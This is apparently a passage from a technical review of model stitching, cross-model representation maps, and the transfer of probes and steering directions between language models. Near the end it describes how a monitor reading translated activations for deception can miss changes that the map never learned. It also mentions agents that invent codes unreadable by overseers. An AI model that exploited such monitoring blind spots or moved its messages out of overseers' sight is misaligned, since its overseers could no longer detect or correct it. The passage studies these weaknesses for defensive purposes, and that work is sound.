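The first to do this were Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They replaced early layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, with layers from three other networks. One had learned from ImageNet, the same collection of labelled photographs as AlexNet, one from Places, a collection of scenes, and one from a mixture of the two. AlexNet's own error rate was 43%. The stitched networks had these error rates:

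| Layers replaced | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on Places | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| First three | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| First five | 50% | 65% | 52% |

When Lenc and Vedaldi passed the activations across unchanged, the error rate was over 99%, so the map was essential. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones, which are more specialized for each network's task.

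Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) found in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that networks with the same design but different random starting weights could be stitched at every layer, with a penalty of at most about 3 percentage points. The penalty was at most about 5 points when one network had learned from labelled images and the other had learned its features without labels. As a control, they stitched in layers from an untrained network. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the map wasn't simply learning the task.

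Unlike CKA, stitching can show that one representation is better than another. Bansal and colleagues made a network trained on 10,000 images more accurate by giving it early layers from a network trained on 25,000. Stitching also ignores irrelevant differences. Appending 1,000 random numbers to every activation would reduce CKA, but the stitching map can discard them. Bansal and colleagues saw their results as evidence for an "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations.

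### Two ways to train the map

Let a(x) be the sender's activation for an input x, b(x) the receiver's own activation at the point where the map joins it, and h the receiver's late layers. We can choose the map T in two ways:

Task-loss matching: minimize the average error of h(T(a(x))) as an answer to the task

Direct matching: minimize the average distance between T(a(x)) and b(x)

Direct matching requires the map to reproduce the activation that the receiver would have computed for the same input, and it doesn't use the correct answers. Task-loss matching accepts any activation that leads to the right answer. Suppose the receiver answers "dog" whenever one number in its activation is above zero, and this number is normally about 1 for a dog. A map that sets it to 50 would do perfectly on task loss, even though the receiver never produces such an activation.

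Lenc and Vedaldi saw an early sign of this difference when they trained maps to compensate for turning an image upside down. From the third layer on, maps trained on the task gave fewer classification errors, but maps trained to match activations came closer to the real activations. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that late layers could be stitched into much earlier layers of another network with high accuracy. They had expected each layer to be compatible with only a few nearby ones. Either networks preserve more detail than people thought, or the map can produce unusual activations that happen to work.

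Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found strong evidence for unusual activations. They trained ten networks of each of two designs, a ResNet and a vision transformer, on the CIFAR-10 images, changing only the random starting weights. For each layer, they checked which layer each measure rated as most similar. Within one network this should be the layer itself, and between two networks of the same design it should be the layer in the same position. The table shows how often each measure picked the right layer:

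| Measure | Same ResNet | Same transformer | Two ResNets | Two transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching with task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitching with direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Under task-loss matching, a layer often scored as more similar to another layer than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity then trained detectors to recognize activations that a given layer would not normally produce. In most cases, the detectors could completely separate the activations produced by task-loss matching from the receiver's real ones. This sometimes happened even when a layer was stitched to itself, starting from a map that changed nothing. When direct matching gave high accuracy, the activations it produced were normal.

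### Stitching networks that use different information

Balogh and Jelasity's networks of the same design had all learned the same task from the same images. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) tested whether stitching can distinguish networks that learned different things, using pictures of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In the main dataset, each digit had its own background colour (every 0 was on red and every 1 on green, for example), so a network could classify the pictures by shape or by colour.

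Smith and colleagues trained the receiver on pictures with random background colours, which forced it to use shape. They trained one of the senders on plain patches of colour with no digits. When they stitched the two with task-loss matching on the main dataset, the stitched network was more accurate than the receiver alone, which is normally a sign that the representations are compatible.

Some information about shape could still have leaked through the sender, so the researchers trained and tested the map on plain colours only, using a receiver that had learned from grey digits. The receiver was 99% accurate on digits, and the stitched network reached 100% on colours at every layer. The map had learned to turn each colour into an activation that the receiver classified as a particular digit.

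They then replaced the sender with random noise, choosing ten random vectors, one for each class, and adding further noise to make 6,000 examples of each. These also worked in the digit classifier. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, accuracy was below 5% at the first two layers they tried but 97–100% at the later ones. Images from ten ImageNet classes also worked in a network trained to recognize ten birds from their songs. At the last layer, the combination classified 88% of the images correctly, compared with the bird network's own 78% on birdsong.

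In the clearest case of mistranslation, Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself with all the labels shifted by one, so that the correct answer for a picture of a 7 was "8". Stitching still succeeded, especially at the later layers, even though the map changed the meaning of every digit.

This is probably because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, so the map only has to send each cluster to a region that the receiver labels correctly. Accuracy fell when the researchers added more noise, which made the clusters overlap. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It shows that training the map on the standard classification loss is equivalent to minimizing the information that the receiver's own activations would add about the correct label once we have the sender's. That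 added information is zero if, for example, the sender's activations encode colour, the receiver's encode shape, and colour alone determines the label.

Direct matching would have prevented the shifted labels, because it ties each picture of a 7 to the receiver's own activation for that picture. But it might not have exposed the colour network. If every 0 in the data is on red, a map can turn "red" into the receiver's typical activation for a 0 and match it closely. We would see the mistake only on a picture where the colour and the digit don't go together, such as a 1 on a red background. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, a reply to Smith and colleagues, similarly attributes the failure to standard stitching not accounting for invariances, which are the changes in the input that a network ignores.

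A successful stitch therefore shows that a simple map can extract enough information from the sender for the receiver to answer correctly on the tested inputs, but not that the two networks have the same concepts.

A failed stitch is also ambiguous, since training may have missed a good map. Smith and colleagues suggest that longer training might have made the noise work at earlier layers. Balogh and Jelasity still consider task-loss matching suitable for showing that two representations are incompatible, which is reasonable given how easily the method succeeds.

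### Describing items by their similarity to anchors

Stitching requires a new trained map for every pair of networks. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid this by describing each item by its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. If a₁, a₂ and so on are a model's activations for the anchors, and e is its activation for a new item, the item's relative representation is:

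r = (cos(e, a₁), cos(e, a₂), …), where cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine depends only on the angle between two activations, so it stays the same if we rotate all of a model's activations or multiply them by a constant. Suppose that "river" and "road" are the anchors and that Model B's activations are those of Model A, doubled in length and rotated by a quarter turn:

| | Model A | Model B |
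|---|---|---|
| Activation for "river" | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Activation for "road" | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Activation for "bridge" | (3, 4) | (−8, 6) |
| Cosine of "bridge" with "river" | 3/5 = 0.6 | 12/20 = 0.6 |
| Cosine of "bridge" with "road" | 4/5 = 0.8 | 16/20 = 0.8 |

The two models' activations for "bridge" look unrelated, but its relative representation is (0.6, 0.8) in both. A classifier trained on Model A's relative representations can therefore use Model B's without further training.

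This works only if the angles between vectors match in the two models. If we instead made Model B by stretching Model A's first axis tenfold, "bridge" would be at (30, 4) and its relative representation would be about (0.99, 0.13). Using anchors doesn't correct this stretch, though a linear map easily could. Working with astronomical images, Hoy and colleagues found that real models can differ in this way.

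Moschella and colleagues tested the method on two sets of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, using 300 anchors and about 20,000 words. Switching to relative representations raised the average cosine similarity between the two embeddings of the same word from 0.01 to 0.86. But only 34–39% of a word's closest neighbours were the same in both sets.

They also trained a classifier to judge whether English product reviews were positive or negative, then gave it relative representations from models for other languages. The anchors were reviews and their translations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the classifier scored 90 in English, 83 in Spanish, 78 in French and 66 in Japanese. With ordinary activations, it scored between 44 and 54 in the other three languages, about the same as guessing.

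The method did worse on tasks with more categories. With four image models and the thousand classes of ImageNet, classifiers scored 73–82 with the model they had been trained with, but only 31–62 with one of the others. The worst results with another model's representations mostly involved RexNet, whose activations had more dimensions than there were anchors. This suggests there were too few anchors to capture everything in its activations.

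### Translating without paired examples

Anchors are paired examples, because both models have to process the same items or items that we know correspond. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, argues that such pairs let us compare models despite the arbitrary coordinates of each. Pairs help because the shape that the items form in each model may not show which items correspond. For example, if four items lie at the corners of a square in both models, we can rotate one square by a quarter turn and it will still fit the other exactly. An irregular shape might fit in only one way.

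Text embeddings, which represent a whole text as one list of numbers, seem to be irregular enough. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called vec2vec that translates between embedding models without any paired texts. Each model has its own small network, called an adapter, which passes embeddings to a shared network. After training, the shared network produces almost the same result for a text whichever model the embedding came from.

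In one test, Jha and colleagues translated embeddings into those of a model called GTR. They then looked for the matching text among 8,192 candidates by comparing each translation with GTR's real embeddings:

| Method | Average cosine with the real embedding | Right text ranked first | Average rank of right text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |
| Optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
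| vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |

Optimal transport is an older technique for matching one whole set of points to another. Its translations were nearly as close to the real embeddings as vec2vec's, but they almost never identified the right text. So a translation can look accurate on average but lose the details that distinguish one text from another.

The training and test texts both came from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions people typed into Google, so this result doesn't measure how well the method works on unfamiliar material. The test also checks only whether the translation identifies a text, not whether another network could use the translation as an internal state.

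### Reading one language model's states through another

Language models are a harder test, because a small error in one word can affect all the words that follow. In *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), a source model processes the text so far. A linear map converts its final activation into an estimate of the target model's final activation, and the target's output layer uses that estimate to choose the next word. Gorbett and Jana fitted the map for each pair of models by direct matching on 4,000 examples. They paired positions according to where each piece of text ended, because models divide text into words and parts of words differently.

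They then gave the combinations 100 questions from MMLU, the test of general knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Source → target | Source alone | Target alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B → Llama 8B | 70 | 58 | 68 |
| Llama 8B → Qwen 7B | 58 | 70 | 48 |
| Llama 8B → Llama 1B | 58 | 42 | 58 |
| Llama 1B → Llama 8B | 42 | 58 | 36 |

The combinations did about as well as the source or somewhat worse, however good the target was. We would expect this if the source alone computes the answer and the target only puts it into words.

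Writing longer replies was harder. Among 23 pairs of larger models, text quality correlated strongly (0.90) with how similarly the two models divided text. All the successful pairs divided at least 67% of the text identically, while all the failed pairs did so for 24% or less. Human judges gave the best pairs an average of 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for good single models and 1.1 for the failed pairs, whose text was incoherent.

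How well the maps worked also depended on the data used to fit them. In a separate test, Gorbett and Jana trained classifiers on one model's text embeddings and tested them on embeddings translated from another. When they fitted the map on texts from the same task, accuracy fell by at most 6 percentage points. When they fitted it on unrelated texts, such as Wikipedia articles and film reviews, accuracy at sorting questions by type fell from 95–97% with the original embeddings to 58–66%. Accuracy at sorting news by topic fell less, from 92–93% to 71–86%.

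Gorbett and Jana also tried activations from one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through Qwen and Llama, but these combinations answered no questions correctly. They concluded that the models are compatible only in the last layer or two, whereas in the image networks early layers were the easiest to exchange. But they read the mapped activations through the target's output layer. If the target's remaining layers didn't process them first, even a perfect map would probably fail, because a middle-layer activation is not yet in a form that the output layer can turn into a word. The result therefore doesn't rule out translation between middle layers.

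### When vision and language don't match

Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are stitched networks. Developers connect a separately trained vision network and language model with an adapter, often a linear map, which they fit using captioned images. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that such models fail at some simple tasks because the vision and language sides represent the relationships between concepts differently.

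They start with the question of when a linear map can translate a set of concepts exactly. Suppose that in the vision network, the vector for "zebra" is the sum of those for "horse" and "stripes". A linear map preserves sums, so the same must hold in the language model. In general, if v₁, v₂ and so on are the vision network's vectors for the concepts and w₁, w₂ and so on are the language model's, an exact linear map exists if and only if, for all numbers c₁, c₂ and so on:

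if c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … = 0, then c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … = 0

To test this, Gideoni and colleagues collected pictures for 746 concepts and used the concepts in 15,455 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". For this example, they calculated queen − king + man and checked whether "woman" was among the ten nearest concepts. All the text models succeeded more than 75% of the time, and all the vision models less than 45%. Many of the concepts, such as countries, are hard to show in a picture.

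The two kinds of model also differed in which scenes they represented as similar. For two photographs of birds, a text model's representations of the captions were almost identical (cosine 0.97), but a vision model's representations of the photographs showed no similarity (−0.06). The two cosines differed by more than 0.4 in about 2% of pairs.

Gideoni and colleagues conclude that no linear map can preserve all the concepts, and that larger models won't solve the problem because images and text contain different information. The first conclusion is too strong in practice. Analogies in real models hold only approximately, so few sums are exactly zero. A linear map can fit any set of concepts perfectly if their vectors are linearly independent. The more important test is whether the map also works for concepts that weren't used to fit it.

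The researchers tested this too. They removed all examples of certain concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas, from the paired images and text used to train the adapter. The vision network could already recognize these objects, and the language model already had the words for them. The table shows how often the combined model named the object in a new image:

| Model | Trained without the concepts | Trained with them |
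|---|---|---|
| Small captioning model (210 million parameters) | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA (7 billion parameters) | 21.5% | 87.3% |

LLaVA described a pizza as "a large, round pie with a crust" and an umbrella as a colourful kite. The first description is partly right, so the adapter carried over some of the object's features even though the model didn't name it. Translation clearly failed on these new concepts, since the vision encoder and the language model both had them and only the link was missing.

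Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different vision networks. Versions whose vision network agreed more with the language model about which items were neighbours tended to do better on four tests of common failures, such as miscounting the legs of a three-legged chicken. Agreement had almost no relationship with scores on two reasoning tests, which makes it less likely that the vision networks that agreed more were simply better in general. The researchers have not yet shown that increasing agreement in a given model would reduce its failures.

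## Does a concept found in one model keep its meaning in another?

Stitching passes a network's whole activation to another network, but an overseer may want to move only one concept. Suppose researchers have labelled thousands of statements as true or false to build a probe for one model. If they could map the probe into a new model, they wouldn't have to label statements again. A carried tool is a probe or steering direction built in one model and mapped into another, while a native tool is one built in the target model. Carried tools have often worked about as well as native ones, but usually only when researchers fitted the map on the kind of input that the tool responds to.

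### How to carry a tool and test it

Many probes and steering directions are differences between two averages. Let x̄₁ be the source model's average activation for texts with the concept and x̄₀ its average for texts without it, so that the tool is δ = x̄₁ − x̄₀. A linear map turns a source activation x into the estimate xW + b. Mapping both averages and subtracting gives:

(x̄₁W + b) − (x̄₀W + b) = δW

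The offset b cancels, so only the matrix matters. In the toy models, Model A's numbers are size and temperature, and the map estimates Model B's numbers as a₁ + a₂ and 3 + a₁ − a₂. The direction for "larger" is (1, 0) in A, which the matrix carries to (1, 1) in B. B's activations average (1.5, 3.5) for the two large objects and (0.5, 2.5) for the two small ones, so the native direction, the difference between these averages, is also (1, 1).

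We can also go in the opposite direction by fitting a second map from the target model to the source, converting the target's activations with it, and applying the source's probe to the result.

To compare a carried tool with a native one, researchers calculate how much of the native tool's effect it reproduces:

recovery = (effect of carried tool − baseline) / (effect of native tool − baseline)

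Suppose a model normally refuses 2% of harmless requests. It refuses 66% when we add its own refusal direction and 45% when we add one carried over from another model. Recovery is the carried direction's increase in refusals as a share of the native direction's increase, which here is (45 − 2)/(66 − 2), or 67%.

High recovery means little unless other directions do worse, because adding any large enough vector can change what a model does. Researchers therefore also add random directions of the same size for comparison. A stricter control is to map a random direction from the source model into the target, in case the map turns every direction into one that the target is sensitive to.

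### Transfers between related models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used ordinary web text to train two maps between the activations of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, one in each direction. They penalized the pair if translating an activation to the other model and back changed it.

They then tried to make the models reply in other languages. Each steering direction was the difference between a model's average activations for text in that language and for its English translation. None of the 163 test prompts asked for another language. The table shows how often the model replied in the intended one:

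| Language | 2B, native | 2B, carried from 9B | 9B, native | 9B, carried from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

Across all 20 languages, native directions worked 54% of the time in the smaller model, while directions carried over by the map worked 29% of the time. Languages that were more common in the web text tended to transfer better, so the map may have had too few examples of the others. In the larger model, recovery for French would be about 850%, but only because the native direction was so weak.

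Directions for following formatting instructions also transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they calculated those directions at the end of chat prompts, which contain special markers that were not in the map's training data.

They also transferred entire sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder for the smaller Gemma model left 21% of the variation in that model's activations unexplained. After transfer to the larger model, it left 42% unexplained. In a smaller pair of models, starting the training of a new autoencoder from a transferred one saved 30–50% of the computation needed to reach high accuracy.

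To find out which features transferred, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the grammar but making the content unrelated. Features that responded to every version, which presumably track grammar, transferred fairly consistently. Features that responded to only some versions tended to transfer either well or badly. One feature in GPT-2 small switched off a later attention head, a component that moves information between words. When transferred to GPT-2 medium, the feature still switched off a head but also switched on another, so it kept its old role and gained a new one.

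*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason to expect concepts to transfer between models that share training data and divide text in the same way. The hypothesis is that the data produce one large set of features, which each model compresses linearly into its own activations. If we could recover the features from one model's activation, we could compress them again in the other model's way, and the two steps together would be a linear map.

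But compression can discard features. If the source keeps features 1 and 2 while the target keeps 2 and 3, no map from source to target can recover feature 3 unless it happens to vary with features 1 and 2. The argument therefore depends on the source keeping the features that the target represents.

Bello and colleagues used a map between the models' activations to carry steering directions from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, then measured how these directions changed the larger model's preferences between pairs of answers. On most tasks, the carried directions' effects correlated closely with those of directions found in the larger model itself. However, the formula adds the map's offset to every carried direction, although the offset should cancel, so part of each one had nothing to do with the concept.

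Also in 2025, Oozeer and colleagues transferred directions from one model to another, both for refusal and for disabling backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's team mostly used a nonlinear network to map between the models, trained it on the same data that they used to find the directions, and had mixed or negative results with linear maps.

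In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) showed that linear maps can also carry concepts between unrelated model families. They took about 16,000 labelled features from Gemma 2 2B and rotated them to fit other models' activations on 500,000 short texts. Because models split text differently, they used each activation's highest value over a whole text instead of matching individual words.

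They then steered Llama 3.1 8B towards ten concepts, such as gardening and video games, and another language model judged whether the resulting text expressed the concept. The score is the percentage of the possible improvement that steering achieved. Averaged over five layers, native directions scored 37.8, directions carried over from another model scored 32.2, and random directions scored 2.5. A map fitted by ordinary linear regression, which has more freedom than a rotation, scored only 4.6, so the choice of map mattered as much as the choice of models.

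### When random directions work as well

Other results are less encouraging. Armstrong and colleagues report that Syed (2026) used ridge regression to map a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. The mapped direction changed the models' behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. This could mean that the mapping lost the concept, or that almost any disturbance produces the behaviour. Either way, the change isn't evidence that the direction kept its meaning. Armstrong and colleagues also report that Agarwal (2026) could steer with most concepts across different designs in models above about 1.7 billion parameters, but that this worked less well in smaller models.

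Doing better than random directions is an easy test, as Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) showed within a single model in *SteerCheck*. They steered Qwen3 14B away from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and adjusted each direction's strength so that all of them disturbed unrelated text equally. The real direction had a larger effect than all 320 random ones. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular to the real one. Their cosines with it had a standard deviation of only 0.014.

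Luo and colleagues then rebuilt the direction 320 times from the same pairs of texts, each time choosing at random which text in a pair counted as the example of the concept. Four of these directions had a larger average effect than the real one, so the real one failed their strict statistical test. All four were very similar to the real direction, with cosines above 0.80, so they probably contained much of the same concept. If a tool carried from one model to another outperforms random directions, it has kept something relevant to the behaviour, but that may not be exactly the intended concept.

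### A test on 110 pairs of models

Armstrong and colleagues tested whether the data used to fit the map could explain these mixed results. They used all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models from five families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, and carried three tools between them:

- A refusal direction, which is the difference between the average activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They added it while the target answered harmless requests and counted how often the target refused.
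- A correctness direction, which is the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers to 50 questions. They used it to choose answers in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.
- A sentiment probe built from 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.

They fitted a general map for each pair on 5,400 ordinary questions from nine subject areas. They then fitted others after adding prompts of the kind that the tool responds to, such as instructions or reviews. The maps never received labels for these prompts. The table shows average recovery for refusal and correctness, and accuracy for sentiment:

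| Map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General, plus the tool's kind of prompt | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| General, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| *No map, random direction in the target* | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

The native sentiment probes averaged 89.5%. A negative recovery means the carried tool chose answers less accurately than the target did by picking the answer it assigned the highest probability.

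Using 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised refusal recovery to 102%, although the worst of 500 runs recovered only 44%. In one example, a prompt asked Llama 3.1 70B for three jobs related to computer programming. The model answered normally with the refusal direction that the general map had carried over from Qwen2.5 7B. With the better map, it replied "I can't help with that information", as it did with its own refusal direction.

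The general map recovered only 16% of the improvement on ARC even though the general data included 600 ARC questions, so similar subject matter isn't enough. The correctness direction uses activations from the end of a question followed by a possible answer, but the general data contained only questions.

These results partly conflict with Agarwal's finding about small models. With the improved maps, refusal recovery was 97% and 102% in the two smallest targets, and a direction from Llama 1B worked in Llama 70B. But size did matter on ARC, where directions from the two smallest models recovered between −25% and 89% of the improvement, while those from larger models all recovered at least 86%.

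Transferring the refusal direction saved no work, because the same 32 prompts were enough to build one directly in the target model that worked almost as well. The transfer is still evidence that the models share a mechanism. Transferring the other tools was more useful, because the target model's unlabelled activations don't show which answers are correct. The ARC direction, transferred using 200 unlabelled questions, did about as well as one built in the target model from 25 labelled questions.

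The refusal direction worked when used, and the other two tools were accurate when checked against known answers. But Armstrong and colleagues measured recovery only in targets whose native tool had a clear effect, because recovery is calculated by dividing by that effect. Their averages therefore don't show what happens when the target lacks the concept. A carried probe also detects whatever the original learned to detect, so if the original tracked what people believe instead of what is true, even a perfect map would preserve that mistake.

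### How much of the tool the data cover

A short calculation shows why the data used to fit the map matter so much. Let X contain the source's activations for these prompts, with one row per prompt and the average of each column subtracted, and let Y contain the target's. The scatter matrix S = XᵀX measures how much the source's activations vary in each direction. Ridge regression with a penalty of λ gives the map's matrix:

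W = (S + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Now suppose that the models really do correspond linearly, so that the target's activation is xA + b plus random noise. Y is then XA plus noise, and on average:

carried tool = δKA, where K = (S + λI)⁻¹S

native tool = δA

The tools differ only by the factor K. Along an axis where the source's activations have scatter s, K multiplies the tool by s/(s + λ). This is close to 1 if s is much larger than the penalty, and 0 if the activations never vary along that axis. The coverage score is the proportion of the tool's length that remains:

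c = ‖δK‖ / ‖δ‖

For example, suppose the activations have a scatter of 99 along the first axis and none along the second, so S is diag(99, 0). Let λ be 1 and the tool be (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1. K multiplies the tool's first number by 99/100 and its second by 0, giving (0.594, 0), so coverage is 0.59. If we add prompts that raise the scatter along the second axis to 9, K multiplies the second number by 9/10 instead. The result is (0.594, 0.72), and coverage rises to 0.93.

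The score also limits the error. Along each axis, K keeps s/(s + λ) of the tool and loses λ/(s + λ). Since s² + λ² is never more than (s + λ)², the squared lengths of the kept and lost parts add up to at most ‖δ‖². The lost part is therefore no longer than ‖δ‖√(1 − c²). Converting it into the target's coordinates can stretch it by at most ‖A‖, the greatest stretch that A gives any vector. If θ is the angle between the average carried tool and the average native one, then:

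sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖‖δ‖ / ‖δA‖

In the example, suppose A leaves vectors unchanged, so κ = 1. With coverage of 0.59, the angle can be at most 54° and is actually 53°. With coverage of 0.93, it can be at most 21° and is actually less than 3°. But κ is larger if A shrinks the tool more than it shrinks other vectors. If κ were 3, even coverage of 0.93 would not limit the angle.

An overseer can calculate coverage without any labels from the target. In more than 16,000 runs, tools with higher coverage tended to have higher recovery. The rank correlation was about 0.7 for the refusal and correctness directions, and 0.45 for the sentiment probe. Refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the native effect on average, compared with 4% for those with coverage below 0.8.

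However, the score depends almost entirely on the source model. If the target lacks the concept, δA is zero and κ is infinite, but coverage can still be high. Coverage also did not predict which pairs of models would work best with a given refusal map. To predict this, Armstrong and colleagues inserted mapped activations into the target and measured how much its next-word probabilities changed. Choosing the source that changed them least raised refusal recovery with the general map from 54% to 67%. The best possible choice would have given 80%.

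### Maps that fail on unfamiliar inputs

Three of the same researchers had previously attributed such failures to the models. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted maps between 20 pairs of models on either TruthfulQA or GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. R-squared was about 0.50 on new TruthfulQA questions and 0.40 on new maths problems. When they used each map on the other dataset, R-squared fell to −3.83 for the TruthfulQA maps and −1.73 for the maths ones. They concluded that models represent verbal and mathematical reasoning in perpendicular parts of activation space.

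The later study of 11 models suggests that the maps failed because they lacked the right data. Its single-subject maps also failed on other subjects (−1.94, compared with 0.48 on their own), but one map fitted on all nine subjects did almost as well as the separate maps did on their own, so a single linear map can suit them all. A nonlinear map raised R-squared only from 0.47 to 0.53, so a curved relationship between the models can't be the main cause of the failure.

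Coverage helps explain why R-squared became negative. A map fitted only on verbal questions can't learn directions that vary only in maths problems, so it drops them. It also tends to predict activations near the average for verbal questions, which can be further from the true activations than the average for maths problems is. In a control, Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps after shuffling one model's prompts. These maps could learn little except the overall average, and their R-squared was −1.44.

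R-squared was again a poor guide to whether a map was useful. In the earlier study, the researchers replaced a weaker model's activations with ones translated from another model that had answered correctly. This corrected 14–50% of the weaker model's wrong answers on TruthfulQA, depending on the pair of models, but the percentage had almost no correlation with R-squared (−0.07). A pure rotation predicted activations worse than guessing the average, although rotation was the best map for steering in Atlas-Alignment. One likely reason is that a rotation can't correct an offset, which makes predictions less accurate but cancels out when we translate a direction.

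These failures are dangerous for an overseer because a probe carried between models keeps giving readings on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a monitor uses a map to translate the AI's activations into another model, then checks them there for signs of deception. If a new situation changes the activations in a direction the map never learned, the map discards the change and the reading may look normal. Fitting the map on a wide range of data helps but doesn't solve the problem. Maps fitted on eight subject areas still had an average R-squared of −0.62 on the ninth.

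A monitor could at least recognize some unfamiliar inputs. A quantity called leverage measures how far an activation x is from the average μ of the data used to fit the map, giving more weight to directions in which those data varied little:

leverage = (x − μ)(S + λI)⁻¹(x − μ)ᵀ

With S = diag(99, 0) and λ = 1, an activation 3 units from the average has a leverage of 9/100, or 0.09, if it lies along the first axis, and 9 if it lies along the second. Armstrong and colleagues calculated leverage only for the prompts that define each tool, and found that higher leverage went with lower recovery (correlation −0.52 for refusal). A monitor could calculate leverage for every new input and treat its readings as less reliable when the value is high.

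The overseer could then collect unlabelled prompts of the unfamiliar kind and refit the map. This would be easy for film reviews but much harder for a form of deception that nobody has seen.

### Reading a concept without controlling it

Sadeghi and Becker found that even in a single model, the best direction for reading a concept can be a poor one for steering. Emneby, Yocum and Allen found a more extreme case in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), using probes for people's birth years in Llama 2 7B. They gave the model prompts such as "{name} was born in 19" for 8,000 people and used the activations at the last part of each name.

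To test a direction v, they took one person born in, say, the 1920s and another born in the 1980s. They changed the first person's activation a so that it matched the second's, a′, along v only:

new a = a + (v · a′ − v · a)v

If the model uses v to represent birth year, its answer for the first person should move towards the 1980s. Emneby and colleagues compared an ordinary least-squares probe, a ridge regression probe and a direction that they had trained specifically to change the answer. Both errors in the table are average squared errors, but the first uses standardized birth years and the second uses decades:

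| Direction | Error in reading the year | Error after changing the activation | Angle from the trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Trained to change the answer | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The ordinary probe predicted the years most accurately, but changing activations along its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as leaving them unchanged.

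This happens because ordinary least squares gives too much weight to directions in which activations hardly vary. Take the axes along which the activations are uncorrelated. If activations have a standard deviation of σ along one of them, and their covariance with the birth year is C, then a probe fitted on n examples gives that axis a weight of:

C / (σ² + λ/n)

Ordinary least squares sets λ to zero. If we scale birth years to a standard deviation of 1, an axis unrelated to birth year still has a covariance with it of roughly σ/√n by chance. Ordinary least squares then gives the axis a weight of about 1/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. With 10,000 examples, that weight is about 0.01 if σ is 1, but 10 if σ is 0.001. A ridge penalty with λ/n = 0.01 reduces the weight of 10 to about 0.001.

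Testing a probe on new examples doesn't always reveal the problem. It did for Llama, where the ordinary probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. But in a small artificial transformer, the ordinary probe's predictions on new examples were about ten times more accurate than those of the ridge probe that worked best for steering, yet the ordinary probe had almost no effect on the output. Its accuracy wasn't due to chance, since a quantity can vary reliably with a concept even if the model doesn't use that quantity.

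Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on the model's output rather than the probe's accuracy. Too large a penalty also made interventions worse, and even the best ridge probe removed only about half of the error in Llama. The calculation applies to probes for continuous quantities such as years, but most probes sort inputs into categories.

An ordinary least-squares probe depends heavily on directions with little scatter, and a ridge map shrinks those directions the most. The probe might therefore transfer badly even if the target model represents the concept. Differences between averages, such as those Armstrong and colleagues transferred, are less prone to this problem because calculating them doesn't involve dividing by the scatter.

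## Can outsiders understand the languages that agents invent?

When AI agents work together, an overseer can monitor the messages they send each other as well as their activations. But agents that learn to communicate by trial and error often invent codes that neither people nor other agents can read, and language models already trained on English sometimes do the same. An outsider can translate some of these codes by working out what a listener can infer about the world from each message.

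### Meaning as a convention

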